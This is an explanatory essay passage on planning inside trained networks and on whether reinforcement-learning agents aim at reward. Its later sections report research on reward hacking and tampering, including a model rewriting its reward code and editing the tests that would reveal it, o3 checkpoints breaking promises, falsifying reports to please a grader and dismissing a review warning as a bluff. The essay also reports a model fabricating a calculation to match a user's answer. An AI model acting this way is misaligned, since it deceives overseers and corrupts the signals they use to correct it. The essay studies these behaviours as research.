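A chess network has less opportunity to refine a plan, since it produces its move in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a 15-layer network from the Leela project with its usual tree search switched off. Leela trains this network to imitate the results of a search that uses the rules of chess, so its training isn't purely model-free. The paper tests whether the network works out what would follow a move or merely recognises positions where a certain move is good.

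The researchers used chess puzzles with one winning move. They kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one didn't, because these seemed most likely to require looking ahead. In one example, White moves a knight to the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the rook hasn't moved there yet.

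To test this, they made a small change to each position that altered the best move. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activity at one square from the altered version into the original. Copying the activity at the square of the player's second move, such as h4, reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%. Most other squares mattered much less, and even the most influential of them would on average have reduced 50% only to about 37%.

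The researchers then found a connection that carries this information back to the first move. It is one of about 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as reducing a 50% probability to 18%. A probe could also identify the player's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

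These results make simple pattern recognition an unlikely explanation for how the network solved the puzzles studied. They don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games, because Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles that it had solved. The opponent's reply also had surprisingly little influence of its own. A planner has to predict that reply, but the network may not need to represent it in the same way, because the reply is an obvious capture in most of these puzzles.

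*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer sequences. Counting both players' moves, information about the fifth move affected the network's choice in many types of puzzle. A probe could still detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy, so the network probably doesn't look much further ahead than that. The results varied a lot with the type of position, and the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most for sequences that began with a sacrifice and ended in checkmate.

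Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each a probability of about half. Disrupting the square of a later move in one sequence often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that the network represents more than one possible future, and that later moves in each affect its choice. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

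### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network with a method that shows which move it would play if it stopped after each layer. They selected puzzles by nearly the same rules as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final layer favoured another. The network solved 23,601 others.

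The network also looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers repeated the earlier tests, the squares of future moves again had unusually large effects, and a probe could again read the winning sequence. But in 68.3% of these puzzles, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Many winning moves involved sacrificing a piece, which is usually a bad idea, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play.

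To test whether this preference was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues weakened it by adjusting the network's activity. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. So the right move was often available inside the network, but a learned preference for safety had kept it from being played.

The network also estimates the chance of winning from any position it receives. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network preferred, so a very short search that tried both moves and compared the estimates would have chosen the winning one.

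### Must a capable agent have a model?

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved mathematically that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must encode a model of its environment, whatever algorithm trained it. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can recover that model.

The method estimates the probability of an action's outcome from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose pushing a door sometimes opens it. The agent is offered two goals for 100 pushes: the door opens at most 50 times, or it opens more than 50 times. A capable agent picks whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. The choice is then repeated with different thresholds. If the agent picks "more than" when the threshold is 60 and "at most" when it is 80, the door probably opens between 60% and 80% of the time. Testing thresholds between 60 and 80 narrows this range, and goals with more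 attempts allow a more precise estimate. Repeating the procedure for every action in every state produces a full table of transition probabilities.

The proof allows the agent to fail sometimes, as long as its chance of success is close enough to the best possible. It assumes that the agent can see the state of its environment, that the rules stay fixed and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent must also accept a huge variety of goals. DRC only ever tries to finish Sokoban levels, so it does not meet that last condition, and the proof doesn't explain why it learned to plan.

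A more basic limit is that the result doesn't show whether the agent plans. The researchers recover a model from the agent's choices, but the proof doesn't establish how the agent makes them. A commuter could have a notebook that lists the best turn for every starting point, destination and set of conditions. Someone could reconstruct a map from the notebook, but the commuter would satisfy the theorem just by looking up turns, without ever predicting where a road leads.

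Such a notebook would be impossibly large for any complicated environment, so a real agent with these abilities would have to compress it. That makes an internal model more plausible, but the agent might still use the model only in part, or only during training. The forgotten chess puzzles show that a network can represent the consequences of a good move without acting on them. The Sokoban edits changed the predicted route and the agent followed the new one, so they are better evidence of planning than a proof that an agent contains information about its environment.

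### Rewarding answers in groups

The same question applies to language models, on a much larger scale. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. Many then improve it with reinforcement learning, for instance by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one.

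A standard policy gradient method for this purpose trains a second network to estimate the expected return, which serves as the baseline. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek removed that network in 2024. In their method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the language model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's reward is compared with the rest of the group:

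Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, Aᵢ is its advantage, G is the number of answers, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes the tokens in an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with limits on how far one update can change the model.

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong answer about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

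GRPO is close to REINFORCE with a baseline. It uses the group's mean reward to estimate the value of the problem for the current policy, but recalculates this estimate each time instead of storing it. This fits Fox and Loewenstein's argument that a policy gradient method can need value estimates to learn even if it doesn't store them.

In its basic form, the method gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a useful prediction, a mistake and a pointless remark, training makes all three more probable. Over many answers, useful steps should appear more often in the correct ones and so be reinforced more. But the formula has no term for whether a step predicted anything or contributed to the result, so rewarding correct answers can encourage anything that tends to accompany them, whether or not it is planning.

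### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a language model can plan ahead even though it outputs one token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit".

The researchers found activity that represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggests that the model did not wait until the last word to look for a rhyme. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to that word, although it no longer rhymed.

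The experiment resembles the Sokoban edits. The model represented where the line would end, and changing that representation also changed the words leading up to it. The two candidate words suggest that the model had more than one ending available. But the experiment gives little indication that the model predicted each complete line and compared them, so it is better evidence for a goal that shapes later words than for a search.

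It is also unclear which part of training produced this ability. People who write couplets often have the rhyme in mind before they finish the line, so a network trained only to predict their text could benefit from anticipating the rhyme. The finding therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught the model to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations of this kind apply to the particular prompts researchers study, whereas their own account of DRC rests on connections that work the same way on every level.

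### When written reasoning does the work

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so writing a long passage lets a model carry out far more steps in sequence than it could in one pass. Waiting gave DRC a similar advantage, but it kept its intermediate results in its hidden activity rather than in text.

Suppose someone tells a language model that the bridge is shut and asks for the quickest way home. The model writes that the detour takes 35 minutes, 5 to reach the junction and 30 more from there, while the ring road takes 22, and it recommends the ring road. Although this text compares routes as a planner would, the model might have selected the ring road as soon as it read that the bridge was shut, and then generated a calculation to match.

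Researchers can test whether the written prediction affects the model's choice by editing the text, as they edited DRC's plan. For example, they could change the detour from 30 minutes to 3, so that the bridge road takes 8, and let the model continue from there. If it now recommends the bridge, the prediction affected its choice. If it still recommends the ring road, either the prediction made no difference or the model corrected the mistake, so a single test isn't conclusive.

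In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. On some tasks the answer often depended on the written steps, while on others the model usually gave the same answer without them. A model that can solve a problem in one pass can answer with little use of the text, so written reasoning is most likely to have no effect on the answer when the problem is easy.

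Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of a model reasoning backwards from an answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, which it couldn't do unaided, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a forward calculation ending in 4. Inside the network, the researchers could see that it had started from the user's answer and worked backwards to choose an intermediate result, 0.8, that would lead to it.

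Written reasoning is most likely to be a real forward computation when the problem takes more steps than the network can complete in one pass, because the text then has to hold the intermediate results. A mistake in one of those results should make the answer wrong. The text may still leave things out. Bush and colleagues compare DRC's revised plans with moments when DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, stops and corrects itself in writing. The comparison is reasonable, but a written correction is only behaviour, whereas for DRC the researchers changed the plan itself and watched the agent carry out the new one.

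## Whether trained agents aim at reward itself

Suppose that whenever a cleaning robot in training puts a piece of litter in a bin, its supervisor presses a button that gives it a reward of 1. Later, the robot can reach the button itself. If it picks the action that it predicts will bring the most reward, it should press the button and leave the litter on the floor. But if training has only strengthened its tendencies to look for litter and carry it to the bin, it may have no representation of reward and no reason to press the button.

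AI safety researchers care about this difference because the robot does the same work in both cases as long as the button is out of reach. A capable agent that aimed at reward might deceive the people who grade it, behave well only when it expected a grade, or take control of the reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. Developers would then have to make the signal very hard to tamper with. If agents don't aim at reward, developers should worry less about the signal and more about which tendencies each reward strengthens. Such agents could still be dangerous, because training can strengthen harmful tendencies.

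### Turner's argument

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is generally not the optimisation target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and, when it can either get reward or complete its task but not both, reliably chooses the reward. An agent could meet this definition without representing reward internally, because the definition concerns what the agent chooses.

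His argument starts from what reward does during training. In a policy gradient method such as REINFORCE, the return that follows an action determines how strongly the update reinforces that action. Reward changes the agent's future behaviour, but nothing in the update makes reward the agent's goal.

Turner then claimed that an update mostly builds on whatever computation produced the action. When the robot puts litter in the bin, its network is probably processing information about litter and bins, so the reward strengthens the connection between seeing litter and picking it up. Reward could most easily become the robot's aim if thoughts about reward were already guiding its actions, but Turner thought an agent early in training would have no such thoughts. He saw no more reason to expect the robot to clean in order to get reward than to expect a robot working in a blue room to clean in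 order to see a blue wall.

By the time the robot understands the button, it already aims at putting litter away. It can predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and make it clean less in future, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. For example, someone who loves her dog doesn't want to become a person who would neglect it.

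He also answers two arguments for the opposite conclusion. One relies on theorems guaranteeing that methods such as Q-learning will find the best policy, which for the robot would include pressing the button. But these theorems assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

The other argument is that training should produce agents that aim at reward, because it selects agents for getting high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If agents are rewarded only for putting litter in a red bin, those that aim at reward, at binned litter or at red bins would all do equally well. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main goal.

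Turner concludes that trained agents will not "intrinsically and primarily" value their reward signal, although they may value it weakly. His claim about what updates do is well supported because it describes the algorithm. He also claims that early agents have no thoughts about reward, which is much less certain because it depends on what the agent knew before training.

In September 2023, he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. He still expected similar conclusions to hold for many model-based agents, but made an exception for agents that choose actions mainly by searching through possible futures and ranking them by an explicit measure of reward.

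### Objections from planning

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objects that the 2023 note limits the claim to agents that don't matter much. People plan at least some of the time, and he considers language models effectively model-based too, because they learned from text to imitate people who plan. He thinks any model-based agent will optimise reward if it is smart and knowledgeable enough.

He also argues that model-free training can produce a planner. His example is a recurrent network that chooses between two levers. Like the network Wang and colleagues trained on the two-step task, it keeps adapting to its recent rewards after its connections are frozen. A training algorithm with no goal has produced a network that adjusts its choices to get reward.

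This is a good objection to inferring from a model-free training algorithm that the trained agent can't pursue reward, and the evidence of planning inside networks trained this way strengthens it. But the recurrent network received its rewards as input, and it could do well in training only by following them. Its behaviour shows that it tracks which lever gives reward, but not that it would tamper with the reward counter instead of pulling the right lever.

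Seth Herd, who has studied dopamine and human decision-making, accepts Turner's claim for purely model-free agents but doubts that capable agents will be purely model-free. He expects capable agents to predict outcomes and choose those with the highest expected reward, unless their designers take great care to prevent it.

People seem to be a counterexample to the claim that trained agents aim at reward itself. Many say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences. Herd thinks they are optimising reward badly, because the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs all the pleasures they would have in the machine. On this view, a better planner would add up those pleasures more accurately.

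Others reply that some very rational people knowingly give up reward for things they care about more, so refusing the machine isn't necessarily a mistake. This example can't settle much, because Herd's account can explain both entering the machine and refusing it.

### What a planner ranks

Branwen's and Herd's arguments give good reasons to expect capable agents to plan. But a planner needs some way to rank the outcomes it predicts, and it doesn't have to rank them by reward. Suppose the cleaning robot has an accurate model and considers two plans:

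| Plan | Litter it predicts in the bin | Reward it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 5 pieces | 5 |
| Press the button | 0 pieces | 20 |

A robot that plans, and can predict exactly what the button does, will clean the room if it ranks plans by how little litter they leave, but will press the button if it ranks them by reward. While the button is out of reach, the two rankings always agree, so the robot's behaviour in training can't show which one it uses.

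The same ambiguity underlies a disagreement about AlphaZero. Branwen says it optimises reward, because it searches for moves that lead to a win and winning earns it reward. Turner says the program as a whole does not. AlphaZero's search considers only legal moves, so it can't find any way to change the result except by playing. Its choices therefore can't show whether it is aiming at a win or at the number that records the win.

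A model-free agent could also learn to press the button. If the cleaning robot bumped into the button during training and received a reward, Q-learning would raise the value of pressing it, and the robot might come to prefer pressing the button to picking up litter, without predicting anything. Turner accepts that this could happen and suggests keeping the button away from an agent until the agent can predict how pressing it would change its behaviour.

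Whether an agent plans does not determine whether it aims at reward. Planning matters more for what a reward-seeking agent could do, because a planner could work out how to reach a reward button it had never pressed.

### Gaming a task or seeking the signal

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often cheat. For example, a model asked to write a working program may instead write one that contains the expected answers to the tests. People call this "reward hacking", and some have asked Turner whether it proves him wrong.

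He replies that the term "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. In specification gaming, an agent earns more reward by producing outputs in an unintended way, such as copying the test answers. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. Turner's essay denied only that training would make reward optimisation an agent's main aim. Researchers still often group the two together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists specification gaming and reward tampering among terms that are synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking.

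The distinction is useful, but some cases are hard to classify. A model that copies the test answers into its code has chosen reward without completing its task, as in Turner's definition, if the task was to write a working program, but it has completed the task if it only had to pass the tests. A clear test of reward optimisation would have to offer the model a reward it could get without even appearing to do the task.

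Turner has also withdrawn part of his original argument. Language models learn about reward and reinforcement learning from text before their own reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore guide their actions from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. A model might learn from text that clever AI systems always pursue reward, and then behave that way itself. For these reasons, Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022.

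He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser by itself. He says that to prove him wrong, a published result would have to show a system that, more than 70% of the time and across a wide range of tasks, chooses a higher reward signal over completing its task. Its developers must not have told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the signal, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

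Even if such a system appeared, Turner doubts that reinforcement learning alone would be the cause. Researchers could refute this prediction by reproducing the result in a model that had never read about AI.

### Tests of tampering

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model would rewrite its own reward. They first trained it on a series of tasks it could game, first by flattery and later by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that could have revealed the edit. A model without this training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 attempts.

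Turner counts the low rate as support for his view. It is good evidence that this model had no strong drive to tamper, particularly since its training had encouraged cheating. But the model is more than two years old and much less capable than current ones, so the experiment is weak evidence of what current models would do or what longer reinforcement learning produces.

Whether an agent inflates its reward may depend on whether it gains by doing so. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examined models that grade their own work. The results suggest that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to wirehead for models of the size tested. The paper warns that a model that understands its situation might still inflate its grades for another purpose, such as influencing whether developers deploy it.

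Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, report behaviour closer to Turner's definition. They used reinforcement learning to train policies that could see a payoff, such as a balance or a score. The policies then chased the displayed payoff in kinds of task they had not trained on, and sacrificed the true task to do so. But the display is part of what the agent observes, like the litter or the red bin, so an agent could learn to pursue the displayed number without aiming at the signal that trains it.

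### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct recent test is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The paper examines whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs change about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

The researchers trained each model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards without showing any AI system acting on that information. They chose this over describing the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve such a description or recognise it as a test.

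In early trials, the researchers found that a model might assume other people want whatever the grader wants. A model that adopts the grader's preferred style could then simply be trying to please its users. To separate these motives, Højmark and colleagues gave the grader and another party opposite preferences, then trained a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. If R is how often the model shows a certain behaviour, the effect of the grader is

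gap = R(grader wants it, other party doesn't) − R(other party wants it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

They applied this method to saved versions, called checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping the promise and finishing its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

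| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, OpenAI's leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leaders want the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was far more sensitive than the early one to what it believed the grader rewarded. This sensitivity also increased between the two checkpoints in a second task, where the model could falsify reports.

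A similar trend appeared with harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. But the increase was not uniform, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

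Training that rewarded cheating also made models more sensitive to the grader. In one test of coding style, the average gap was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, and 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat by editing its tests. The same kind of training increased the gap from 2 points to 15 for another model, Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. But the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model rather than to the method. Bias in the documents could also favour the grader, although it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints that learned from the same documents. The evidence that the gap grows during reinforcement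 learning comes from a single training run, so other models may behave differently.

These results are strong evidence that language models trained with reinforcement learning can represent reward in a way that affects their choices. They don't refute Turner's prediction, because a model that breaks its promise still completes its task and doesn't interfere with the reward signal. The experiment shows that a model will put the grader's wishes ahead of its developers', but not that it would give up the task to get reward.

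### Why motives remain uncertain

Models sometimes write about reward before they act. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that o3 did this more as its reinforcement learning continued, before safety training. In one test, the model considered which answers to give a safety board "to maximize final reward". It also searched more often for a grader in its environment. In at least one test, the model mentioned grading and oversight more often although its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

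However, OpenAI found that the model's written reasoning did not directly show why it took misaligned actions. The critical essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show this kind of reasoning at all.

Turner lists several explanations for why a model might produce a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model may mean only that it wants to do well, it may be repeating how AI systems talk in its training texts, or it may want reward as a means to something else. It may also value reward for its own sake, and only this explanation matches the aim that Turner's essay was about.

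*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simple test on o3 that shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. The model is directly instructed to give one kind of answer, but a hint suggests that a different answer will earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released version of o3. It sometimes followed the hint even after a warning that people would review its reasoning if it did, and it often reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

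In the discussion of the test, one of the researchers argues that the right conclusion from o3's reasoning is "we can't tell what it is", though a common reaction was that the model simply wanted reward in the current episode. A model that wanted to influence its own future training might seek reward just as often, because a high score could protect its other goals from change. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't separate these cases either, because both kinds of model do what they believe the grader rewards as long as grades affect what they want.

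Behaviour in less controlled settings is just as ambiguous. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. An agent could study a scorer because it wants a high score for its own sake, or because it thinks its task is to get a passing score.

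A model can also stop mentioning its grader while still choosing actions to satisfy it. In a test where o3 could falsify records, OpenAI found reasoning about grading or oversight in 54.9% of samples from the late checkpoint and 2.7% of those from the released model. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Safety training may have given the model better reasons for being honest or taught it to leave the old reasons out of its written reasoning.

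Researchers can look for unwritten reasoning in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that weakening this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. As with the edits to the Sokoban network's plans, this is better evidence of what causes the behaviour than the model's own account. But a model that aims at reward for its own sake and one that aims at it as a means to something else would both need to represent the grader, so finding that representation doesn't show which kind of model it is.
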